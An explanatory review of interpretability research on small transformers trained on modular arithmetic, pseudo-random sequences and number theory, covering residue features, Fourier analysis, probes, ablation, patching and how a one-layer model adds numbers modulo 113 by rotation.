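# What small transformers trained on arithmetic and number theory represent inside, and whether it amounts to an algorithm

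## What are these models trained to do, and what is a residue class?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers also build very small transformers, often with a few hundred thousand or a few million adjustable numbers, and train them only on arithmetic tasks such as adding two numbers modulo a prime, continuing a pseudo-random sequence, finding a greatest common divisor, or taking a step in the Collatz sequence (halve an even number; triple an odd one and add one). They then examine the vectors the trained model computes while producing an answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the operations inside it.

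Studies of these models repeatedly find that integers with the same remainder on division by some small number tend to have similar internal representations. Researchers disagree about how much this implies, and in particular about when it shows that a model runs an algorithm.

### Inside a small transformer

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a model small enough to describe in full. The model adds two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113.

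The model reads *a*, *b* and an equals sign as three tokens, the units of a transformer's input. For each token, it looks up a learned vector of 128 numbers, called an embedding. Every integer from 0 to 112 is a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56. The embeddings start out random, so any order among them after training was learned. The model adds to each embedding a second learned vector that depends on the token's position.

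The attention heads then move information between positions. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at every position it may read from, divides the results by √d, where d is the length of a key, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at that position is the average of the values under those weights. In symbols, the outputs at all positions are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values. This model has four heads working in parallel, and it adds their outputs to the vector already at each position.

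The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on each position separately. Each of its 512 units computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Another matrix turns the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers, which the model again adds to the running vector. Attention and the MLP together make up a layer, and this model has one layer.

Finally, an output matrix converts the vector at the equals sign into 113 scores (logits), one per possible answer, and the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts all the matrices in small steps so that the right answer scores higher. Their dimensions give a total of roughly 226,000 adjustable numbers.

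Other models in this literature are mostly larger versions of the same design. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that one layer with a single head was enough to continue a pseudo-random sequence when the modulus stayed fixed, but that at least three layers were needed for moduli absent from training. Adding layers does not always help, though. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, mostly used four layers. When he varied the model size on one version of the task, a one-layer model with under 300,000 parameters reached 93.3% accuracy and a 24-layer model with 714 million reached 93.4%.

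Some of these models have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced this design with six layers in each part. The encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder writes the output one token at a time, using an extra set of attention heads to read the encoder's output. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used four encoder layers and one decoder layer for Collatz steps. Other models have only one of the two parts. Babei, Charton and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Euler Factors of Elliptic Curves*, trained an encoder-only model with about 4.2 million parameters to predict one number attached to an elliptic curve from 24 others.

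### Residue classes

The expression *n* mod *m* means the remainder when *n* is divided by *m*. All the integers with the same remainder form a residue class. For example, 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on are one class modulo 4. A residue feature is a direction or pattern in a model's internal vectors that depends on which class an integer belongs to.

Remainders from several divisors can narrow down a number far more than a single remainder does. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two of the divisors share a factor larger than 1 (they are "pairwise coprime"), the remainders determine the number up to multiples of the divisors' product.

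Dividing 17 by 2, 3 and 5 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 2. The product of the divisors is 30, and 17 is the only number from 0 to 29 with these remainders. The numbers in that range that leave 2 on division by 5 are 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and 27. Only 2 and 17 also leave 2 on division by 3, and of those two, only 17 is odd. Within this range, the triple (1, 2, 2) can therefore stand in for 17. This works because the divisors are coprime. With the divisors 4 and 6, which are not, 1 and 13 both give (1, 1), even though 13 is well below 4 × 6.

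A residue number system writes each number as a list of remainders, which lets addition happen in each slot separately, with no carrying between them. With moduli 2, 3 and 5, the number 8 is (0, 2, 3) and 17 is (1, 2, 2). Adding them slot by slot gives (1, 4, 5), which reduces to (1, 1, 0), the remainders of 25. For a sequence with modulus 7776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, the system that Tao and colleagues describe splits each number into its remainders modulo 32 and modulo 243.

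When the modulus is a power of one prime, such as 2048 = 2¹¹, the theorem can't split it into smaller moduli. Instead, the residue classes nest. The odd numbers, for example, divide into those that leave 1 and those that leave 3 modulo 4, each of these classes divides again modulo 8, and so on. This nesting is visible in binary, where the last digit gives *n* mod 2, the last two give *n* mod 4 and the last three give *n* mod 8. The numbers that leave 1 modulo 8 are exactly those whose binary form ends in 001.

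### Why the number base matters

Many arithmetic models receive each integer as a sequence of digits rather than as a single token. The choice of base then determines which remainders can be read directly from the digits and which the model has to compute.

In base *B*, a number *n* with last digit d₀ equals d₀ + d₁B + d₂B² + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the digits to its left. If *m* divides *B*, every term after d₀ is a multiple of *m*, so *n* mod *m* depends only on the last digit. In base 10, as Charton notes, the last digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. In base 24, it gives the remainder modulo 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24. In base 11, it gives only the remainder modulo 11, because 11 is prime.

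Parity in base 11 therefore depends on every digit, because every power of 11 is odd. The number is odd exactly when the sum of its digits is odd. For example, 173 is 2, 5, 5 in base 8 and 1, 4, 8 in base 11. Its last digit in base 11 is even, although the number is odd. The table shows the calculation each remainder requires. The multipliers in the sums are the powers of the base, reduced modulo the divisor.

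| Remainder of 173 | From base 8 (2, 5, 5) | From base 11 (1, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| modulo 2 | last digit 5, so 1 | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, so 1 |
| modulo 4 | last digit 5, so 1 | 8 + 3×4 + 1×1 = 21, so 1 |
| modulo 8 | last digit 5, so 5 | 8 + 3×4 + 1×1 = 21, so 5 |
| modulo 11 | 5 + 8×5 + 9×2 = 63, so 8 | last digit 8, so 8 |

The parity of a sum over all the digits is hard to learn from examples because changing any one digit by one flips it, so a model that accounts for every digit but one still does little better than chance. Charton and Narayanan point out that transformers struggle with such modular sums, and their results are consistent with this. On the same Collatz task, accuracy reached 99.7% in base 24 and 37% in base 11. Those two figures alone are weak evidence, because the base also changes the length of the inputs and the number of different digits. But Charton and Narayanan trained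 models in all 56 bases from 2 to 57, and accuracy reached 88% or more in nearly every even base while staying below 80% in most odd bases.

Finding a remainder inside a model doesn't show that the model learned to compute it if the last few input digits already determine it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained a model on base-8 digits and fitted a simple classifier to its internal vectors to recover *n* mod 16. The classifier was right every time, but it was also right every time on an untrained network with random weights, because the last digit and one bit of the digit before it already contain the answer. Finding parity inside a base-8 model is similarly unsurprising, but the same finding would need more explanation in a base-11 model, or in one like Nanda and colleagues' where each integer is a single symbol.

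### Why researchers choose arithmetic

Arithmetic tasks have correct procedures that can be written down, so we can say what steps to look for inside a model, which we can't do for a task like continuing an English paragraph. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained models to report one digit of a number. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a position *D*, the model must report the digit that multiplies *B* to the power *D*. That digit is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. A model that follows the formula must compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, then the rounded quotient, so these are the values to look for inside it.

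The data cost nothing either, and this helps in two opposite ways. Charton drew pairs of numbers up to a million, which makes 10¹² possible pairs, and generated fresh ones throughout training, so his models could hardly have memorised the test questions. Nanda and colleagues' task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained on 30% of them and could test the model on every single one of the rest. (In that setting the model fits its training examples long before it gets the others right, a delay known as grokking.)

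Researchers can also check a proposed mechanism against an algorithm they already know, which is why Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, say algorithmic tasks suit interpretability. Their one-layer model worked on strings of reflections that describe the symmetries of a triangular tiling, and its attention patterns prompted them to state and prove two small theorems about those strings. They also warn that such checks have not ended disagreement, since two groups of experts have given different accounts of what transformers learn when they multiply elements of a finite group.

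*In-Context Algebra* (2025) lists several studies that found periodic structure in the number embeddings of pretrained language models, similar to what small models develop on modular arithmetic. This similarity is a reason to take the small models seriously, but it is not evidence that an explanation of one kind of model applies to the other.

### Functions, algorithms and three different claims

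A function pairs inputs with outputs. In this report, an algorithm is a stated procedure with named intermediate quantities that gives the right output for every input in a stated range. Many algorithms can compute the same function.

Addition modulo 113 shows the difference. One procedure adds *a* and *b* as ordinary integers, producing the plain sum as an intermediate quantity, and subtracts 113 if that sum is 113 or more. Another places the numbers around a circle like the hours on a clock, turns *a* and *b* into angles, adds the angles and reads the answer from the resulting position, without ever computing the plain sum. A table of 12,769 memorised answers has no intermediate quantities, so it computes the function without being an algorithm in this sense. All three give the same answer to every question, so testing their answers cannot distinguish them. Charton and Narayanan likewise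 write out two procedures for their Collatz task. One counts binary digits beforehand to find how many times to repeat each operation, and the other tests whether the number is odd or even after every step.

The stated range matters because nobody can test a model on all integers. Darade and Thorat's models were given numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, which supports a claim only about numbers up to 999.

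With this definition, the statement "the model has learned residues" can mean at least three things:

1. **A feature is present.** Someone who looks at the model's internal vectors can tell, say, whether the input is odd.
2. **The model uses the feature.** Erase it, or swap in the value from another input, and the answers change the way they should if the model relied on it.
3. **The model carries out a stated procedure.** The named intermediate quantities all occur, each one is computed from those before it, and the answer comes from them.

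Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. The untrained network in Gomezjurado Gonzalez's experiment contains perfect residue features but computes nothing of interest. A model could also use parity to rule out half of the possible answers, then guess among the rest using learned tendencies. It would pass any test of whether it uses parity, but it would not be following a procedure that always gives the right answer.

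In Darade and Thorat's digit-picking models, the quotient N/Bᴰ could be decoded at the position where the model reads *D*, but the answer positions did not read it from there. Simple linear formulas recovered both Bᴰ and the quotient from the internal vectors at that position with high accuracy, in roughly the order in which the textbook method would produce them. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions receive from that position with the corresponding vectors from a different question. The answers changed when the other question had a different *D*, but not when it had a different *N* or *B*, although either would change the quotient. Darade and Thorat keep their conclusion narrow because they did not analyze the last stage, where the answer positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*. The computation there may still be orderly arithmetic of some other kind.

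## How do PCA, probes and attention maps reveal a residue feature?

Most searches for residue features start with a list of vectors, one for each integer the model can take as input. In Nanda and colleagues' model, for example, these can be the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 112. Researchers can't see the patterns by reading the list, so they reduce it to something they can plot or score. Below, e(n) is the vector for the integer *n*, either its embedding or a vector from deeper in the model while it processes *n*.

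### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors differ most. It first subtracts the average vector from each one. Any direction, written as a vector *u* of length 1, then gives each integer a coordinate u·e(n), and the variance of those coordinates measures how far the integers spread out along *u*. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Software computes them together as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each vector entry and the covariance of each pair of entries.

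A small example shows how residue classes appear. Each integer *n* from 0 to 11 has three coordinates: *a*(−1)ⁿ, *b* cos(π*n*/2) and *b* sin(π*n*/2), where *a* and *b* are positive.

| n mod 4 | Integers | a(−1)ⁿ | b cos(πn/2) | b sin(πn/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | a | b | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 | −a | 0 | b |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 | a | −b | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 7, 11 | −a | 0 | −b |

Each coordinate averages to zero. The square of the first coordinate is always a², so its variance is a². The second coordinate is ±b for half of the integers and 0 for the other half, so its variance is b²/2, and the third has the same variance. The product of any two coordinates also averages to zero, so the three axes are principal components, ordered by their variances.

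If a² is larger than b²/2, the parity axis is the first principal component. With a = b = 2, the variances are 4, 2 and 2. A plot of the first component puts even numbers at 2 and odd numbers at −2. A plot of the next two components shows a square with one residue class modulo 4 at each corner. The square may be rotated, because these two components have equal variance and PCA can return any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane. If a² is smaller than b²/2, the square takes up the first two components and the parity axis is third, so a plot of the top two components doesn't show that axis.

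PCA uses no labels. The researcher colours the points by remainder only afterwards, so the grouping comes from the vectors themselves. Tao and colleagues found the same order as in the first case, parity and then a split modulo 4, in the embeddings of a model trained on pseudo-random sequences with modulus 2048. However, PCA ranks directions by variance, so a direction the model relies on heavily could appear far down the list. PCA can also mix several residue features of similar variance.

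### Periods and the Fourier transform

A residue feature repeats as *n* increases, and the discrete Fourier transform measures repetition directly. For *N* integers it is

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn), with ν = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N−1)/N.

Here ν is a frequency in cycles per unit increase in n, and the complex exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave. If a coordinate of e(n) oscillates at frequency ν, its products with the exponential add up. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The power at ν is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the coordinates of F(ν).

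Suppose that e(n) depends only on *n* mod *T*, and that *T* divides *N*. Write n = r + mT, where *r* is the remainder. All the integers with remainder *r* share one vector, so they contribute that vector times e^(−2πiνr) times the sum of e^(−2πiνmT) over *m*. The terms of this last sum are evenly spaced around the unit circle and cancel unless νT is a whole number, in which case each term equals 1. A dependence on *n* mod *T* can therefore produce power only at multiples of 1/T. In the worked example, the parity coordinate produces power 12a² at frequency 1/2, and the square produces 6b² at each of 1/4 and 3/4.

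A strong wave doesn't always correspond to a small residue class, though. Nanda and colleagues found sizeable power at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies in their embeddings. One of the six was 14/113, which has a period of about 8.07. Numbers that are 8 apart get nearly the same value on this wave, but the mismatch builds up, and because 113 is prime, the wave repeats exactly only after 113 steps. So this Fourier feature doesn't sort numbers by their remainder modulo 8.

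### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether weighted sums of each vector's entries can predict a chosen property. For remainders modulo *T*, it has a weight vector w_r and a constant b_r for each class *r*. Given an integer *n*, it computes the score w_r·e(n) + b_r for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual version, logistic regression, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and adjusts the weights to make the correct classes as probable as possible. Because the researcher supplies the labels, a probe can pick out a direction that PCA would rank near the bottom.

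This freedom also lets a probe fit labels that the embeddings don't encode. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) probed 1,000 integers with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. With more dimensions than points, a linear probe can usually reproduce any labelling of the points it was fitted to, even a random one. Only its accuracy on other integers is informative, so they fitted each probe on 90% of the integers and tested it on the other 10%.

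Accuracy also needs a baseline. Getting 55% right is barely better than guessing for parity but impressive modulo 10. Fu and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which for *T* equally large classes is

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Chance gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 100%. An accuracy of 55% is a κ of 10% for parity and 50% modulo 10.

### Why a Fourier spike can mislead

A Fourier spike at period 10 and a successful probe modulo 10 need not go together. Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that relates them by comparing two kinds of scatter. Let μ_r be the average vector of class *r*, and μ the average of all the vectors. The between-class scatter S_B is the average of (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ and describes how far apart the class averages lie. The within-class scatter S_W is the average of (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ and describes how widely the members of a class spread around their own average.

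Φ_T is the total power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. At these frequencies the wave has the same value for every member of a class, so Φ_T depends only on the class averages, and the variances in S_B sum to exactly Φ_T/N. In the worked example, Φ₂/12 is a², the variance along the parity axis.

The theorem has two parts:

1. If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify *n* mod *T* above chance.
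2. Φ_T can be as large as you like while no linear classifier does more than slightly better than chance.

For the first part, zero power means that all the class averages are the same. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing properties from vectors, explains why a linear probe then fails. With a convex loss, such as logistic loss, the probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all classes have the same average, the probe can do no better than ignore its input.

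This covers only probes that minimise such a loss, but the theorem is worded more broadly. The square from the worked example is a counterexample to the literal wording. It has no power at frequency 1/2, and its even and odd numbers have the same average, yet the linear rule "even if the cosine coordinate is above b/2, otherwise odd" gets 9 of the 12 integers right. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point that when the averages are equal, a fully fitted logistic probe outputs a constant on its fitting data, but other linear scores can still be informative. The gap matters little for Fu and colleagues' experiments because they used logistic regression.

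They proved the second part with a one-dimensional embedding, e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋. The term with *B* shifts every class average by the same amount, so Φ_T depends only on *A*. With T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 5, Φ₁₀ is the same whether B is 0.03 or 50. If B = 0.03, each class covers a stretch of about 3 and the classes start 5 apart, so they form ten separate bands and a linear probe can be perfect. If B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n. The last digits then repeat 0, 1, 2, …, 9 along the line, and a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%.

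This proves that power is not enough, but the number line's power falls off smoothly with frequency and has no peak at 1/10. Trained models provide better evidence that a visible peak can mislead.

Fu and colleagues trained three networks on the same ten billion tokens of web text: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) and an LSTM (an older recurrent design that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward). Each had between 232 and 320 million parameters and read every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token. All three developed Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same spikes appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The probe results, however, differed. Modulo 10, κ was 85% for the transformer and 78% for the Gated DeltaNet, while the LSTM and the plain counts stayed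 at chance.

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but it lacked a direction along which the classes were well separated. For a direction *v*, the ratio vᵀS_Bv / vᵀS_Wv compares the spread of the class averages along *v* with the spread inside the classes. The LSTM's highest ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues show that the power Φ_T determines this ratio only to within a factor of (T−1) times the condition number of S_W, which is its largest variance in any direction divided by its smallest. The LSTM's condition number was 8,569, so for T = 10 the two bounds differ by a factor of about 77,000, and the power alone barely constrains the ratio. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, lowered the condition number to 1,048 and raised κ modulo 10 to 39%.

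They also kept the transformer fixed and damaged its training text in various ways. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, but the probe scores fell after some of them.

| Training text | κ modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers in view of one another | 77.2% |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No number in view of another | 45.0% |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
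| Runs of numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | about chance |

So how often each number occurs is enough to produce the spikes, but separable classes also depend on the context in which the numbers appear. The unchanged model later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one with redrawn numbers. This is only weak evidence that separable classes help, because redrawing the numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about them.

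A probe can score low even when the information is present. On the unchanged text, κ was 85.4% modulo 10 but only 63.5% modulo 5, or about 87% and 71% in accuracy, even though the last digit of a number fixes its remainder modulo 5. Merging the first probe's ten answers into five pairs would therefore beat the second probe. The information is there, but a single weighted sum per class can't fully extract it, just as no straight line can separate two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

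In transformers trained only on arithmetic, the probe results depended on how the numbers were written. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each output token was then a sum modulo 1,000 (plus a carry), and the probes modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every number fitted in one token, the probes stayed near chance, although one of these models learned to answer unseen sums. Addition in base 15 produced classes modulo 3, 5 and 15, while addition in base 16 produced none.

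Fu and colleagues suggest that base 16 fails because 16 can't be split into coprime factors, but that can't be the whole explanation. The modulus 2048 can't be split that way either, and Tao and colleagues' embeddings still sorted the numbers modulo 2 and 4. The tasks differ, and the nested classes may be more useful in pseudo-random sequences.

Fu and colleagues list the work of Nanda and colleagues among studies that infer modular structure from a spectrum. The warning applies to using the spectrum as evidence, but Nanda and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, in which they removed frequencies from the model and measured how much its performance suffered.

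### Reading an attention map

An attention map is a table of one head's attention weights, with a row for each position that reads and a column for each position it can read from. Plots show larger weights as darker or brighter cells, depending on the color scale.

In the sequence 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6, 3, each number is the previous one plus 5, modulo 8. The positions are numbered from 0 to 7. Suppose an attention head gives a score of 5 to the position four places back and 0 to the others. At position 7 it can read from eight positions, and softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), about 95%. Positions 6, 5 and 4 likewise read mostly from positions 2, 1 and 0, so the attention map shows a diagonal line four places below the main diagonal. If the line stays in the same place when the input changes, the head selects by position. A head that selects by content, such as one that reads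 from the largest number so far, has bright cells that move with the input.

In this sequence, the number four places back always has the same remainder modulo 4 as the current one. For example, position 7 holds 3 and position 3 holds 7, and both numbers leave remainder 3. A head that attends two places back reads a number with the same parity. When remainders repeat at known distances, a diagonal line in the attention map is a clue to which remainders the head could be reading.

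The attention map is only a clue, because it leaves out the values that the head moves. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the map as the half of a head that we can read directly and the values as the opaque half. Our head could copy the remainder modulo 4, the whole number, or something that later layers ignore. Heads with similar maps can also carry different content. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined a language model layer in which most heads helped, at least weakly, to attend to the previous token, and found that they largely wrote to different parts of the vector. To find out what a head carries, researchers apply PCA or a probe to its output.

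In models with very short inputs, positions matter less and researchers plot attention against the input numbers instead. Nanda and colleagues computed one head's attention weight on the token *a* for every pair *a* and *b*, and found that it rose and fell with frequency 35/113.

### Ablation, erasure and patching

PCA, probes and attention maps can show that a feature is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe has no connection to the model's own output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then confirming them by changing the model's internal vectors and observing the effect. Findings from PCA and attention maps need the same confirmation.

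Ablation is the bluntest way to test whether a model's answers depend on a component, such as an attention head, at all. You overwrite the component's output and measure how much worse the answers get. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

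Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, gave their models hand-built number vectors with a separate cosine and sine pair for each prime. Removing the pair for a prime that mattered to the modulus cut accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while removing the other pairs had almost no effect in most set-ups. This result is easy to interpret because the features were built to be separate. Components that a model has learned by itself often do several jobs at once, so removing one may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to remainders. Disabling a component can also make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that take over when another head is disabled, and cite a case where they replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

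Direction erasure removes one property from a vector and leaves the rest in place, to test whether the model's answers depend on that property. Ablation can only show that they depend on a whole component. The simplest version of erasure picks a direction *u* of length 1 and replaces a centred vector *x* by x − (x·u)u, so the vectors no longer vary along *u*. LEACE picks the directions from the covariance between the vectors and the labels. Afterwards all the classes have the same average on the data used for fitting, so by the argument above logistic probes can no longer detect the property. No other linear edit that equalises the class averages changes the vectors less on average.

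Residue classes make erasure harder to interpret because they nest. Erasing parity from the worked example with LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, and a logistic probe for parity then fails completely. But the square formed by the residues modulo 4 remains. Its cosine coordinate, when squared, is b² for every even number and 0 for every odd one, and an MLP can learn to approximate this squaring. A linear probe can also read parity within parts of the data. Among the integers that leave 0 or 1 modulo 4, for example, a straight line separates even numbers from odd ones. He and colleagues found a similar effect in image embeddings, where an attribute erased by LEACE remained detectable among images with the same task label. A model that still answers correctly after erasure may therefore have been using parity all along and reading it from the square formed by the residues.

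In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, save an internal vector, run the model on a second input with the matching vector overwritten by the saved one, and look at the new answer. Darade and Thorat used this method to find that the answer positions ignored the quotient. Researchers can use patching to predict a specific wrong answer, whereas ablation can only damage the answer.

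Suppose that a model computes *n* mod 6 by combining *n* mod 2 from one component with *n* mod 3 from another. For the input 4 the two remainders are 0 and 1, and for the input 3 they are 1 and 0. If we run the model on 3 but patch in the parity component from 4, the remainders become 0 and 0, and the model should answer 0, which is wrong for both inputs. We would not expect that answer from a model that had memorised a separate answer for each number, so an output of 0 is much stronger evidence that the model combines the remainders than a drop in accuracy would be.

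The direction of the patch also matters. Let 4 be the "clean" input, whose answer we want to explain, and 3 the "corrupted" one. Patching from clean to corrupted, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Neither component in this model is sufficient, because the answer for 4 depends on both remainders. Patching from corrupted to clean, or noising, tests whether a component is necessary. Both components are, since either patch spoils the answer. With a backup head, by contrast, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found in several settings that the choice of corrupted input and success measure could also change which components looked important.

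Patching can only reveal the parts of a computation that differ between the two inputs. If we patch between 4 and 1, which are both 1 modulo 3, the component that carries *n* mod 3 has the same output in both runs and appears to do nothing.

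## How does a transformer add two numbers modulo a prime?

Modular addition is the task researchers can explain most completely in a small transformer. The work began when people noticed an odd training curve, before they knew what the models were computing.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers to fill in missing entries of tables, such as the table of *x* + *y* modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol. In their best-known run, they trained a model on half of the table for division modulo 97 (which amounts to subtraction with the numbers relabelled, as the next section explains). The model got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it made almost no progress for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to do equally well. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

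The gap in that run is unusually wide. The researchers had switched off weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the model could generalise at all. With more data, accuracy on the training and held-out questions rose more or less together. On a table of permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data near that limit increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training changes they tried.

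Power and colleagues plotted the output vectors of a model trained on modular addition and found that numbers differing by 8 lay next to each other along a curve. They remarked that the network tends to organise numbers by their residues. A wave with a period of 97/12, or about 8.08, would explain the arrangement better than residues modulo 8. It nearly repeats every 8 steps, like the wave of period 8.07 in Nanda and colleagues' embeddings, so 0, 8, 16 and so on would lie side by side.

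### Adding by rotation

A year later, Nanda and colleagues worked out what their one-layer model does with such waves. If w = 2πk/113 for some whole number *k*, each integer *n* can be placed on a circle at the angle w*n*. Adding 113 to *n* adds *k* full turns, so the position depends only on *n* mod 113. Rotating by w*a* and then by w*b* therefore lands on the point for (a + b) mod 113, as in the clock procedure described earlier.

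They call their proposed procedure Fourier multiplication. It has three steps:

1. The embeddings supply cos(w*a*), sin(w*a*), cos(w*b*) and sin(w*b*) for a few values of *k*.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) and add up the results for the different values of *k*. The highest total is the prediction.

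The formulas for the second step come from multiplying two points on the circle, written as complex numbers:

(cos wa + i sin wa)(cos wb + i sin wb) = (cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb) + i(sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb).

The left side is e^(iwa) × e^(iwb), which equals e^(iw(a+b)), or cos(w(a+b)) + i sin(w(a+b)). Matching the real and imaginary parts gives

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
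sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For the third step, put a + b in place of *a* and −*c* in place of *b* in the cosine formula. Since cos(−x) = cos x and sin(−x) = −sin x,

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) sin wc.

The third step is easy for a network because, for each *c*, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that can be entries of a matrix. The second step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which no weighted sum can do.

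Here is the whole procedure for 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1 and k = 2. For k = 1, the cosine and sine of 3w are −0.90 and 0.43, and those of 6w are 0.62 and −0.78. The formulas give −0.22 for cos(9w) and 0.97 for sin(9w), which are also the cosine and sine of 2w. The sum has wrapped around to 2. The third step then gives these scores:

| Possible answer c | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Total |
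|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at 2, so their sum is largest there. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours. The second wave partly cancels the first at those neighbours, which widens the lead to 1.60. Adding a third wave, with k = 3, would bring the right answer to 3 and every wrong answer to exactly −0.5.

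Using several waves matters more when the modulus is 113. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same answer scores −0.990 with k = 35, so adding the two waves puts its total far below the right answer's. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 on both of these waves, but its score with k = 52 is negative.

### The evidence in the trained model

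Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence that their model follows this procedure. Some of it uses the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The trained model's loss on unseen pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 4.73 for guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers.

The weights and internal vectors are periodic throughout. The embeddings have six strong frequencies, and later parts of the model use five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. In each of the four heads, a constant plus waves in *a* and *b* at a single frequency explains at least 97.9% of the variance in the attention weight on *a*. A Fourier transform of the output scores over both inputs has only 20 sizeable components, four for each key frequency. The misleading spikes in Fu and colleagues'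 language models arose because some numbers appeared more often than others in the training data. That can't be the cause here, because a random 30% of all pairs contains every number about equally often. Many procedures could produce periodic vectors, so periodicity alone doesn't show which one the model uses.

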